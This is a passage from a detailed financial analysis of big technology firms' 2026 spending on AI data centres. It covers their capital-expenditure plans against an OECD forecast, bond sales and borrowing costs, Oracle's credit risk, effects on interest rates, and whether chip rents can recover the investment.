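| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $63–73 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | over $50 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $49–59 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | 84% | $205–225 billion |

To meet their combined plans, the firms need to spend only about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, but their individual plans look less realistic. Meta would have to increase its quarterly spending by at least 40%, and Alphabet by at least 23%. Amazon would have to cut its spending by more than a third, even though its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. The Amazon figure is a rough estimate, made by subtracting the other three firms' spending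 from the total so far, but it suggests that Amazon will spend more than $220 billion. Alphabet and Meta may well fall short of their plans, which would partly offset Amazon's extra spending.

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%, of the company's third-quarter spending. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company's plan for the year also includes robots and satellites.

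The firms have not yet given spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Jassy thinks AWS can grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027 than it is growing now. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, an average of $250 billion a quarter, which is 19% more than they spent in the third quarter of 2026.

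### Can the OECD's forecast still be right?

If the four firms spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, $1.77 trillion of the $3.5 trillion would be left for 2028 to 2030, or $590 billion a year. Annual spending would have to drop by 41% after 2027 and stay at that level.

The $1 trillion is a guess, so it is worth trying other figures for 2027:

| Spending in 2027 | Left per year, 2028–2030 | Compared with 2026 |
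|---|---|---|
| $730 billion (no growth) | $680 billion | 7% lower |
| $840 billion (third-quarter pace) | $643 billion | 12% lower |
| $1 trillion | $590 billion | 19% lower |
| $1.17 trillion (60% growth) | $534 billion | 27% lower |

The four firms' 2026 spending of $730 billion is already above the average of $700 billion. Even if their spending doesn't grow in 2027, either the forecast was too low or they will cut spending below its 2026 level before the end of the decade.

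The no-growth case depends on how leases are counted, though, and the firms count them differently. Amazon's $220 billion is cash spending and excludes equipment and buildings acquired through finance leases, which added nearly $3 billion in the third quarter. Meta includes its repayments on finance leases, while Microsoft seems to include the full value of its finance leases when they begin. The analysts' estimates that the OECD added up may not treat Microsoft's leases the same way. If the estimates exclude leases worth a quarter of Microsoft's $170 billion, the comparable total for 2026 would be about $690 billion, and the firms could spend that much each year for five years without exceeding the forecast. But if the firms spent $1 trillion in 2027, they would still have to cut back to about $600 billion a year afterwards to stay within it.

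The firms could cut spending to $590 billion a year and still add computing power. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, so equipment bought from 2022 to 2024 would need replacing from 2028 to 2030. The big firms' capital expenditure from 2022 to 2024 totaled about $560 billion. If 65% of it went on such equipment, the share at Alphabet now, replacing it would cost around $120 billion a year. Even if equipment lasted only four years, the cost would be about $300 billion a year.

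Contracts make a sudden cut harder. Alphabet's $1.08 trillion of commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), although some of that money is for goods that Alphabet will resell. There is also little precedent for a deep cut. The big American firms' spending fell by only 3% in 2023.

Analysts don't expect one. By August they thought that the four firms and Oracle would spend $5.3 trillion by 2030. If Oracle accounts for $0.5 trillion of that, the other four would spend $4.8 trillion, $1.3 trillion more than in the OECD's forecast. After spending $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, they would have a little over $1 trillion a year left for 2028 to 2030. Analysts therefore still seem to assume that spending will more or less stop growing after 2027, as they earlier assumed it would after 2026.

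### The other five firms

The OECD's forecast leaves about $120 billion a year for Alibaba, Apple, IBM, Oracle and Tencent combined. If they spend that much in 2026, the nine firms together will spend about $850 billion, more than the $4.1 trillion forecast's average of $820 billion a year.

They may well spend more. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. TrendForce's list has ByteDance and the Chinese search company Baidu in place of Apple and IBM, which are on the OECD's. Subtracting $730 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft leaves $227 billion in 2026 for Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent would stay within $120 billion only if ByteDance and Baidu accounted for nearly half of that.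 This is only a rough check, because TrendForce may count the four big firms' spending differently.

TrendForce also forecasts higher spending in 2027 than Fitzgerald does. If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft keep the same share of TrendForce's total, they will spend about $1.17 trillion that year.

### Higher prices or more computing power

A firm's capital expenditure can rise because it buys more computing power or because the same computing power costs more. Jassy blamed higher memory costs for Amazon's increase from $200 billion to $220 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Memory chips hold the data that a processor is working on, and AI servers need a lot of them. Amazon will apparently pay 10% more for about as much computing power as it had planned.

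A plausible rise in the price of memory could have this effect. If servers are 65% of a firm's capital expenditure and memory is a fifth of the cost of a server, memory makes up 13% of capital expenditure. A 77% rise in its price would then add 10% to the total.

Memory will probably stay expensive for some time. Microsoft expects higher memory and storage costs to push up its spending in the first half of 2027, according to 李. The same news site reported in October that SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, had sold all its capacity until 2029 and that demand was twice what it could supply.

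In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion on a base of $957 billion. Much of this increase also comes from price. *机构：预估2027年超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额破1.5万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, reports that TrendForce raised the forecast because it expects servers to cost more, shortages to push up component prices, and some suppliers to demand payment in advance. None of these factors would give the cloud companies more computing power.

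Unlike price rises, advance payments change only when a company pays. If Microsoft pays in 2027 for memory that arrives in 2028, its spending is higher in 2027 and lower in 2028. This makes a drop after 2027 slightly more plausible, but it doesn't change the five-year total unless companies are still paying early in 2030 for later deliveries.

Higher prices could account for most of the increase in the four firms' plans since the start of the year. That increase is about $100 billion, using the middle of each range and reversing Microsoft's accounting change. Only Amazon's $20 billion clearly comes from higher prices. But if higher memory prices also added 10% to the other three firms' original plans, price would explain about $65 billion of the increase. This is a guess, and it depends on Fitzgerald's estimate of what Microsoft first planned.

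Most of the growth in spending since 2025 must still come from larger purchases, not higher prices. Even if everything the four firms bought in the third quarter cost 25% more than a year earlier, they would have bought 47% more than they did then. Jassy said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is over two million a year.

The OECD's total is in dollars, so higher prices push spending above the forecast just as extra building does. Prices could fall again if memory makers catch up with demand, and the firms could then spend less from 2028 to 2030 without building less. But removing a 10% price increase from $1 trillion of spending would only reduce it to about $910 billion, still far above $590 billion.

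### What could slow the building

Microsoft made its $5 billion cut in October because deliveries under some of its contracts for GPU capacity slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), an article on another Chinese financial site. The site suggests that the suppliers may be specialist cloud companies.

IREN, one such supplier, had aimed for AI cloud revenue of more than $4 billion a year but has pushed that target back into 2027, EconoTimes reports. Its AI cloud revenue in the latest quarter was $200 million, or $800 million a year at that rate.

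CoreWeave, a larger specialist, had a similar problem in 2025. That November it cut its planned capital expenditure for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, partly because a developer was late with a data centre. Fortune (2025) reported that the affected customer agreed to a later schedule and that CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. CoreWeave also expected its spending to rise sharply in 2026.

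Microsoft's cut is much smaller, about 3% of its plan, and also looks like a postponement. Microsoft cited the late deliveries as one reason its spending will grow faster in early 2027. Moving $5 billion from 2026 to 2027 doesn't affect a forecast for 2026 to 2030. Delays would make the OECD's total more accurate only if they pushed spending beyond 2030 or led firms to cancel projects.

A shortage of electricity could slow investment. In March, S&P Global (2026) called power the main constraint on new data centres, and noted that Microsoft and Amazon now describe their growth in gigawatts rather than in servers or chips. Each had added at least one gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025. Morgan Stanley estimates that AI data centres cost $29 million per megawatt, or about $29 billion per gigawatt, so a lack of power for a few large sites could delay a lot of spending.

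New grid connections take two to seven years. A company that applies for one in late 2026 might not get power until 2033, and it would have little reason to buy the chips, the most expensive part of a data centre, much before then. Local opposition can add to the wait. Residents who worry about noise, water use or electricity bills can fight a planning application, and a company that loses has to find another site with enough power.

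## 2026: how much the firms borrowed and at what price

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. Those three firms and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Higher capital investment explains nearly all of the fall. In the third quarter, the four firms' free cash flow was $88 billion lower than a year earlier and their capital investment was about $96 billion higher, so their operations brought in about as much cash as before.

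Alphabet's shortfall for the quarter was $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and bought inventory for the AI systems it sells. Meta's shortfall was $2.1 billion, according to *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026), and was its first in more than a decade, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). Microsoft was the exception among the four and expects its free cash flow to stay positive in its financial year to June 2027.

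### Bond sales by firm

On 30 November, Brill (2026), who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, counted about $229 billion of bonds sold by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026 in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*. The count was already out of date because it left out $25 billion of bonds that Microsoft sold on 29 October, the day after it announced its results. Brill wrote that Microsoft had sold none in 2026. dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (2026) reports the company's announcement of the sale.

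Brill also seems to have missed two sales by Meta. Meta told the US securities regulator on 3 November that it was selling $15 billion of bonds, according to 东方财富网's *Meta将通过五期美元债券发行募资150亿美元* (2026). A day later it sold €9 billion of bonds, worth about $10 billion, in its first sale outside the United States.

The dollar figures support both corrections. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, counts $182 billion of dollar bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle up to the end of October. Brill's dollar figures come to $158 billion, and adding Microsoft's $25 billion gives $183 billion. Brill's $25 billion for Meta must therefore leave out the November sales. With all three sales included, the five firms sold about $279 billion:

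| Firm | Dollar bonds | Bonds in other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion | $99 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Meta | $40 billion | about $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Microsoft | $25 billion | none reported | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion | none reported | $25 billion |
| Total | $198 billion | about $81 billion | $279 billion |

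This is consistent with an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies, which put the big technology firms' bond sales at $223 billion by early September, according to Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*. The $50 billion that Microsoft and Meta raised in the autumn brings the total to $273 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the same five firms. The bottom of that range is almost the same as Brill's uncorrected total.

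Companies have issued $599 billion of AI-related debt so far in 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). The total covers all kinds of debt, including loans and the bonds of riskier companies. SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, have each sold $25 billion of bonds. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the total to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027. The OECD expects the nine firms to raise the same amount from bonds, but over five years.

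The five firms' bond sales were much larger than the gaps in their cash flow. The four firms other than Oracle sold about $254 billion of bonds, although their combined free cash flow over twelve months was still positive, at $62 billion. Some of the money is for dividends, share buybacks and old debt, such as the $4 billion of bonds that Microsoft has to repay in February. But much of it must be for later spending. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the company would look for outside money when the terms were attractive. Brill expects the big firms' free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027, and a firm that expects such a shortfall has good reason to borrow in advance.

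### Which OECD scenario 2026 resembles

In the OECD's base case, the nine firms sell an average of $238 billion of bonds a year. Five of them have together already sold 17% more than that, not counting any bonds sold by Alibaba, Apple, IBM or Tencent.

The five firms' spending was also high, so the share of capital expenditure that bonds could cover is a better test. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI-Related Debt is Changing the Bond Market* reproduces Vanguard's consensus estimate of $777 billion for their capital expenditure in 2026. The $279 billion of bonds is 36% of that. The OECD assumes 29% in its base case and 50% in its high case, so the 2026 share is clearly above the base case but closer to it than to the high case.

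Adding the other four firms is unlikely to change this. Even if they sold no bonds, they would have to invest about $185 billion in 2026 to bring the ratio down to 29%. The OECD's forecast leaves only about $120 billion a year for those four and Oracle combined.

Vanguard's figures also show how much the ratio varies from year to year. They appear to cover only dollar bonds, since the 2025 figure of $93.3 billion matches Atkins's for the US market.

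| Year | Dollar bonds sold by the five firms | Capital expenditure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 billion | $97 billion | 52% |
| 2021 | $42 billion | $131 billion | 32% |
| 2022 | $48 billion | $159 billion | 30% |
| 2023 | $17 billion | $154 billion | 11% |
| 2024 | $20 billion | $241 billion | 8% |
| 2025 | $93 billion | $416 billion | 22% |
| 2026 | $198 billion | $777 billion (estimate) | 25% |

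If only dollar bonds are counted, 2026 looks unremarkable. The ratio was twice as high in 2020, when the firms had plenty of cash but borrowed because interest rates were very low. This is another reason to give the OECD's 29% little weight.

The ratio could also fall if the firms raise money in other ways. 정 reports that Meta is working on a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion more, partly by selling shares. In January, BIS economists considered selling shares an unattractive way to pay for data centres. If Meta goes ahead, it will need to sell fewer bonds to build the same amount.

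### Borrowing in euros, sterling and yen

About 29% of the five firms' bond sales in 2026 were in currencies other than the dollar. Bank of America puts the share at 30%, double what it was earlier, according to Catenaa, a financial news site. In one week of March, Amazon sold €14.5 billion of bonds and also made a $37 billion sale in dollars, the year's largest by any company. Alphabet became the fourth-largest corporate borrower in sterling after a single round of sales, and in May it was planning its first yen bonds, according to 每经网's *Meta启动首次欧元债券发行* (2026).

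The firms borrow abroad mainly to find new lenders. Many American funds already own a lot of these firms' bonds and limit how much they will lend to any one company. In July, *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors were selling older bonds from Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle to make room for new ones. A European pension fund that has never lent to Meta can buy its bonds without having to sell older ones first.

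Interest rates are also lower in euros. Meta paid 4.3% on its shortest euro bonds, which run for just over four years, and 5.85% on dollar bonds due in 2031. If Meta needs dollars to buy chips, it has to exchange the euros and will later need euros to repay the bonds. It can pay a bank to fix the future exchange rate, but the price reflects the gap between euro and dollar interest rates and uses up most of the saving. Meta can avoid this cost by spending the euros in Europe or by repaying the bonds from its European advertising revenue.

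### Who buys a 40-year bond

Microsoft's longest new bonds fall due in 2066 and Meta's longest euro bonds in 2065. Few ordinary savers want to lend for that long, but life insurers and pension funds do, because they have promised to pay people decades from now.

Suppose an insurer owes $100 million in 40 years. If it can earn 6% a year for the whole period, it needs to set aside only $9.7 million today. If it buys a ten-year bond instead, it will have $17.4 million when the bond matures. If interest rates have dropped to 4% by then, that money will grow to only about $56 million over the remaining 30 years, leaving the insurer $44 million short. A 40-year bond removes most of this risk, but not all of it, because the insurer has to reinvest the interest it receives each year.

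Brill writes that long-dated bonds were fairly scarce at the start of 2026, so insurers and pension funds probably welcomed the first big sales. The bonds are no longer scarce, and buyers that already hold enough of them to cover the payments they have promised have no special reason to want more.

### What the firms paid

The average spread on American investment-grade bonds was still just under 80 basis points at the end of November, according to Brill. Heavy borrowing by the technology firms had not noticeably raised other highly rated companies' borrowing costs relative to the government's.

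Microsoft paid even less than that on some of its bonds. Its spreads were 45 basis points on five-year bonds, 65 on ten-year bonds and 95 on 30-year bonds. It is one of only two American companies with the top AAA rating from both Moody's and S&P. Söderlund (2026), in *Storslam för Microsoft*, reported orders for more than four times the amount on sale.

Atkins compares the new bonds with those from Microsoft's previous sale, in January 2017. The ten-year bonds sold then had a spread of 85 basis points and an interest rate of 3.3%. The new ones have a narrower spread but pay 5.55%, because the US government's own ten-year borrowing cost doubled in between, from about 2.45% to 4.9%.

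Meta paid 5.85% on its bonds due in 2031. If government yields hardly moved in the five days between its sale and Microsoft's, that implies a spread of about 110 basis points, more than twice Microsoft's spread on five-year bonds and well above the investment-grade average. Yet Meta's AA- rating is the fourth-highest of the ten investment-grade steps. S&P has kept that rating but changed its outlook from stable to negative, which means a downgrade has become more likely.

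Investors placed €53 billion of orders for Meta's €9 billion of euro bonds, a European record for a corporate bond sale. The previous record was €31 billion, set by the brewer AB InBev in 2016. 정 attributes the demand to the high interest rate, so the orders may not reflect confidence in Meta. 每经网 reported that Meta initially offered about 140 basis points over the European benchmark rate on the shortest bonds and 370 on the longest. Investors also tend to order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order.

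New bonds usually pay slightly more than similar ones already on the market, to persuade investors to buy them. Microsoft's existing bonds due in 2057 traded at a spread of 74 basis points in the week of the sale, while it sold its new bonds due in 2056 at a spread of 95. Part of the 21-point difference exists because the older bonds pay less interest and trade at a lower price, which some investors prefer. The older bonds' spread had also widened by about 15 basis points during October, so investors were already demanding more to lend to Microsoft before the sale.

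Demand has been weaker at times. Amazon's $25 billion debt sale in July drew the weakest demand of any by a big technology firm since Meta's the previous October, according to Dina.

The five firms paid a combined $10 billion of interest in 2025. The $279 billion of bonds sold in 2026 will add about $15 billion a year if their interest rate is similar to that on Meta's euro bonds. Rijo (2026), in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*, puts the interest on those at €479 million a year, or 5.3%. The firms can easily afford this. Brill calculates that their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their yearly earnings by $323 billion. But these are earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so they exclude the cost of chips wearing out or becoming obsolete.

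### Oracle

Oracle is much closer to the limit of what it can safely borrow. On 9 July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk, or debt below investment grade, and blamed the company's AI spending. The Straits Times reports that Oracle has $125 billion of debt, that its cash reserves are shrinking every quarter, and that a large data centre in New Mexico may be late. A delay matters more to Oracle than to Microsoft because Oracle needs the rent from customers such as OpenAI to repay what it borrowed to build.

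In late October, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 275 basis points a year, compared with 116 for Meta's, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At Oracle's price, a seller of this insurance would break even if Oracle had a 4.6% chance of defaulting each year and bondholders recovered 40% of their money after a default. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers want a profit for taking the risk.

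Another downgrade could hurt Oracle well before it had trouble paying its debts. Its bonds would drop out of the investment-grade indices, and funds that track those indices would have to sell them, as would some insurers. Investors who buy riskier bonds have less money to lend and would want a higher interest rate to take on that much debt from one company.

### Stricter terms for data-centre projects

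Lenders to individual data centres have started to ask for more protection, according to Brill. They want borrowers to repay more of the loan in the early years and to offer more collateral. They also want stronger leases, and they prefer finished buildings to ones still under construction.

Project borrowers also pay more. American data-centre developers have paid up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds for their projects, according to 董 in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, an account of a Bloomberg report. Riskier specialist cloud companies have paid more than 9%, according to The Straits Times. In October, investors sold the bonds of one of these companies, CoreWeave, because they were worried about its growing debt, and the prices of other companies' debt fell too.

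Brill stands to benefit from tougher terms and higher interest rates, since Invesco lends to such companies and is holding money back in the hope of better deals. However, the prices also support Brill's view. Investors are still willing to finance AI data centres, but they charge weak borrowers far more than strong ones.

### Does this borrowing raise everyone else's interest rates?

The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5.3% in early October, its highest level since 2002. Interest rates on mortgages and car loans tend to follow this yield. Some analysts partly blame AI borrowing for the rise. Mark Malek, chief investment officer of Siebert Financial, told The Straits Times that an investor who might have bought government bonds could now buy Microsoft's instead. The government would then have to offer more interest to find other buyers.

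This explanation overstates the role of the bond sales. Suppose Alphabet wants to build a $10 billion data centre and holds $10 billion of government bonds. It can sell those bonds, or keep them and sell $10 billion of its own. Either way, other investors have to provide $10 billion. The pressure on interest rates comes mostly from how much the firms invest, and they would cause much of it even if they never borrowed.

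Two other economists' accounts of the effect avoid this problem. Christopher Wood of Jefferies argues that building data centres uses so many chips and so much electricity and labour that it pushes up prices, which makes it harder to keep long-term interest rates down. Johanna Chua of Citigroup thinks AI's demand for capital is raising the neutral interest rate, the rate at which a central bank neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If Chua is right, central banks will have to keep rates higher than before to hold inflation steady.

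Wood estimates that AI investment accounted for nearly 48% of American economic growth in the year to June 2026. Chris Della Fave, of the fund-raising adviser Post Oak Group, puts AI's share of corporate bond sales at 25%, up from 4% two years earlier. 董 reports that cloud companies and data-centre developers accounted for a third of the growth in global bond sales in 2026, and that Amazon has become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, ahead of France and Britain.

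The last two figures exaggerate how much AI companies compete with governments. They come from Bloomberg's global total of $6.61 trillion for companies and governments combined, but the OECD reports that governments in its member countries alone borrowed $17 trillion in 2025. Bloomberg's total presumably leaves out government bonds sold at auction, as most French and British ones are.

The OECD expected governments to borrow $1 trillion more in 2026. AI-related debt of all kinds had grown by $373 billion by late November, a large increase for one industry but little more than a third of what governments were expected to add. Most of the governments' $17 trillion predated the AI boom.

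There are several other explanations for high interest rates:

- **Inflation.** The war against Iran and high energy prices have pushed up inflation. Investors want more interest when they expect money to lose value, and the main central banks expect to keep policy tight going into 2027.
- **Government deficits.** In March, before most of the year's AI bond sales, the OECD was already blaming large government debts and worries about repayment for keeping yields high.
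- **Central bank sales.** Central banks bought huge amounts of government debt in earlier crises. As they reduce their holdings, other investors have to own more of it.
- **Hedge funds.** They held 7% of US government bonds at the end of 2025 and have since cut their share. They can sell much faster than a pension fund.

The timing of the rise in yields also counts against a simple link with the big firms' bond sales. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold $132 billion of dollar bonds by the end of July. 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)时隔9年重返美国投资级债市 拟筹250亿美元加码AI投资* (2026) dates a $25 billion sale by Alphabet to 6 August, and Microsoft sold another $25 billion on 29 October. Together these sales equal exactly Atkins's total of $182 billion. The five firms therefore seem to have sold almost no dollar bonds in the twelve weeks between the last two sales, yet government yields peaked in that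 period. By the day of Microsoft's sale, the ten-year yield had fallen back to about 4.9%.

AI may still have had an effect. Investors knew that more bond sales were coming and may have demanded higher yields in advance, and other AI companies kept borrowing. The narrow average spread doesn't rule out an effect either, because the gap between government and company interest rates would stay the same if AI investment raised both by the same amount.

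AI investment probably pushes interest rates up, but by less than inflation and government borrowing do. Neither Wood nor Chua estimates the size of the effect. If AI investment raised mortgage rates from 7% to 7.1%, an American household borrowing $400,000 for 30 years would pay about $27 more a month. The effect would grow if AI companies borrowed the $1.2 trillion that Goldman expects in 2027, twice as much as they had borrowed by late November 2026.

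## Whether the investment can earn its cost

A data centre has to earn much more than the interest on the money that paid for it, because its owner also has to recover that money before the equipment becomes useless. If an investment I lasts n years and the owner wants a return of r a year, the yearly payment it needs is

I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks use the same formula to work out mortgage payments. For a data centre, the payment is the revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. The table shows how much an investment of $1 trillion must bring in each year to earn 10%.

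| Useful life | Yearly payment needed |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion |
| 4 years | $315 billion |
| 6 years | $230 billion |
| 20 years | $117 billion |

Over six years, an average of $167 billion of the yearly payment recovers the investment, and the other $63 billion is the return. Halving the equipment's life to three years doubles the amount needed each year to recover the investment. The equipment's life matters much more than the rate of return, since a firm that accepted 7% would still need $210 billion a year over six years.

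If the nine firms spent 65% of the $4.1 trillion (Alphabet's current share) on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last 20, they would need about $780 billion a year after running costs. Analysts expected the big American firms to earn about $725 billion in cash from all their operations in 2026. Some of the $780 billion doesn't have to be new money, because part of the spending replaces servers that already earn some of that cash, and part pays for things like Amazon's warehouses.

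### How long the chips last

Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers and networking equipment over six years. If it spends $130 billion on them in 2026, it will record a cost of about $22 billion a year. If it spread the cost over three years instead, it would record $43 billion a year, and its yearly profit before tax would be $22 billion lower.

The choice doesn't affect how much cash Alphabet has. But if the equipment became worthless after three years, Alphabet would have to record the remaining $65 billion as a loss all at once (a write-down). A firm can therefore report good profits for years on equipment that never earns back its cost.

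O'Shei (2026), in *AI infrastructure does not amortize like concrete*, argues for a shorter life of about four years for an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, and one to three years for many older or cheaper chips under heavy AI use. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a personal blog post that gives no data for them. His criticism of another blogger, Matteo Raso, is stronger. Raso had spread $5 trillion of AI investment over 20 years to get an affordable $250 billion a year. If 65% of the money buys equipment that lasts four years and the rest is spread over 20, the cost is about $900 billion a year, before any return.

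A chip can also stop being worth running while it still works. If a data centre can't get more electricity, its owner may replace working chips with new ones that do more with the same power. If new chips are scarce, the owner will keep the old ones and move them to less demanding jobs. Both power and chips were in short supply in 2026, so owners had reasons both to replace old chips and to keep them.

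The OECD warned in its December outlook that AI hardware might become obsolete before it earns back its cost. According to *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？OECD这么估算* (冯, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Yicai, the OECD found that computing power per dollar has grown by 49% a year for the most advanced AI chips, while the quality-adjusted cost of AI data-centre infrastructure has fallen by only 20% since 2023, or about 7% a year. Both figures can be right if more expensive memory, electrical equipment and building materials have partly offset the cheaper computing on the chips.

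How much an old chip can earn depends on how fast the cost of new computing falls, because a customer won't pay more to rent an old chip than the same computing would cost on a new one. If that cost falls by 7% a year, the owner can still charge 69% of the first-year rent in the chip's sixth year. If it falls by 33% a year, which is equivalent to 49% annual growth in computing per dollar, the owner can charge only 14%. The owner then has to earn far more at the start, as the table shows for $1 trillion of chips and a 10% return.

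| Yearly fall in rent | First-year payment needed, six-year life | First-year payment needed, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| None | $230 billion | $402 billion |
| 7% | $269 billion | $430 billion |
| 33% | $452 billion | $555 billion |

When rents fall quickly, whether a chip lasts three years or six matters much less, because it earns most of its income in the first three. The speed at which rents fall may therefore matter more than the chip's lifespan, which is the main subject of public argument.

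Rising prices for new equipment help the owners of old chips by making the alternative more expensive, but they hurt anyone who is still building. The OECD points out that if prices rise faster than performance, a firm has to invest more for the same computing power and therefore earn more from it.

### What customers pay to rent computing power

Rents for AI computing were high in 2026, but only on short contracts. On 21 October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion to build, and used $40 billion a year as the revenue it could bring in. At those figures, it would pay for itself in about 15 months, not counting running costs. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Huang's revenue figure with prices that builders have disclosed and found that it matches contracts of three to six months.

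| Length of contract | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million (CoreWeave) |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million (HSBC's estimate for SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google) |
| 3 years | over $20 million (IREN) |
| 5 years | $9.7 million (IREN's contract with Microsoft) |
| 5 years | $13.45 million (average for Nscale) |
| 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million (IREN's contract with Nvidia) |

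The prices aren't perfectly comparable. The Nvidia contract, for instance, is priced on the power the computers use, which excludes power for cooling.

Cape Fear Advisors put the cost of building, spread over five years, at $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year, before any return. To earn 10%, the owner needs $11.3 million to $15 million a year after running costs. The $9.7 million that Microsoft pays IREN is less than this, so IREN can earn 10% on a project with average costs only if the building and chips still bring in money after the contract ends. The Nvidia contract covers the cost of building, but leaves only $3 million to $7 million a year for electricity and everything else.

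The high short-term prices strongly suggest that computing power was scarce in late 2026 and that owners of working chips could make a lot of money, but they are weak evidence about 2030. An owner who was sure the price would stay at $40 million would not agree to a five-year contract at $18 million. Owners accept some of the discount in exchange for certainty, since lenders are more willing to finance a project with a long contract, but owners probably also expect prices to fall.

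### The estimate of $3.7 trillion a year

Van Nieuwerburgh has calculated how much revenue all the AI data centres planned in the United States would need. He estimates that a typical 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for the power supply. He then scales this cost up to the capacity he expects companies to build.

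In the September version of Brown's paper, companies complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and have another 118 gigawatts under construction. This costs $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year. Brown reported that the data centres would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year, or roughly 9% of GDP, to earn a 10% return.

Both totals fell in the version that Van Nieuwerburgh published in October through the National Bureau of Economic Research. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) puts the new figures at nearly $9 trillion of investment and $3.55 trillion of yearly revenue. In this version, companies complete slightly more capacity by 2032 (188 gigawatts), but the new total leaves out later projects. In March he had estimated $8.2 trillion for 200 gigawatts.

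The revenue figure follows almost directly from the formula for the yearly payment. If $6 trillion of the $9 trillion buys equipment that lasts six years and the other $3 trillion buys buildings and power supply that last 20, the owners need $1.73 trillion a year after running costs. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes they keep half of their revenue after those costs, so they need $3.46 trillion a year in revenue, close to his $3.55 trillion.

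His result therefore depends heavily on two assumptions:

| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| Equipment lasts six years, owners keep half of revenue | $3.55 trillion |
| Equipment lasts six years, owners keep a third | $5.38 trillion |
| Equipment lasts three years, owners keep half | $5.7 trillion |

The estimate is easier to judge per megawatt. Spread over 188 gigawatts, $3.55 trillion is about $19 million per megawatt a year. Short contracts in 2026 paid twice that, three-year contracts paid slightly more than $19 million, and all the five-year contracts in the comparison paid less. If equipment lasts only three years, the owners need about $30 million, which only the short contracts clearly reach. Data centres could therefore earn their cost at the prices of late 2026, but only if those prices last while the country's computing capacity multiplies.

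Van Nieuwerburgh doubts that they will. Brown quotes him as saying that, as in every property cycle, "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply". In a typical cycle, offices are scarce and rents are high, so many developers start building. The offices take years to finish, and rents stay high in the meantime, so still more developers start. Then all the buildings open together and rents collapse. AI data centres also take years to build, and today's rents reflect only the ones that have already opened.

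There are good arguments on the other side, and Van Nieuwerburgh gives some of them. Vacancy rates are at record lows, and developers build only when they know who the occupant will be. That protects developers more than tenants. If Meta and Microsoft each lease enough buildings for the growth they hope for, and only one of them grows that much, every building will have a tenant but much of the computing power may have no paying customer.

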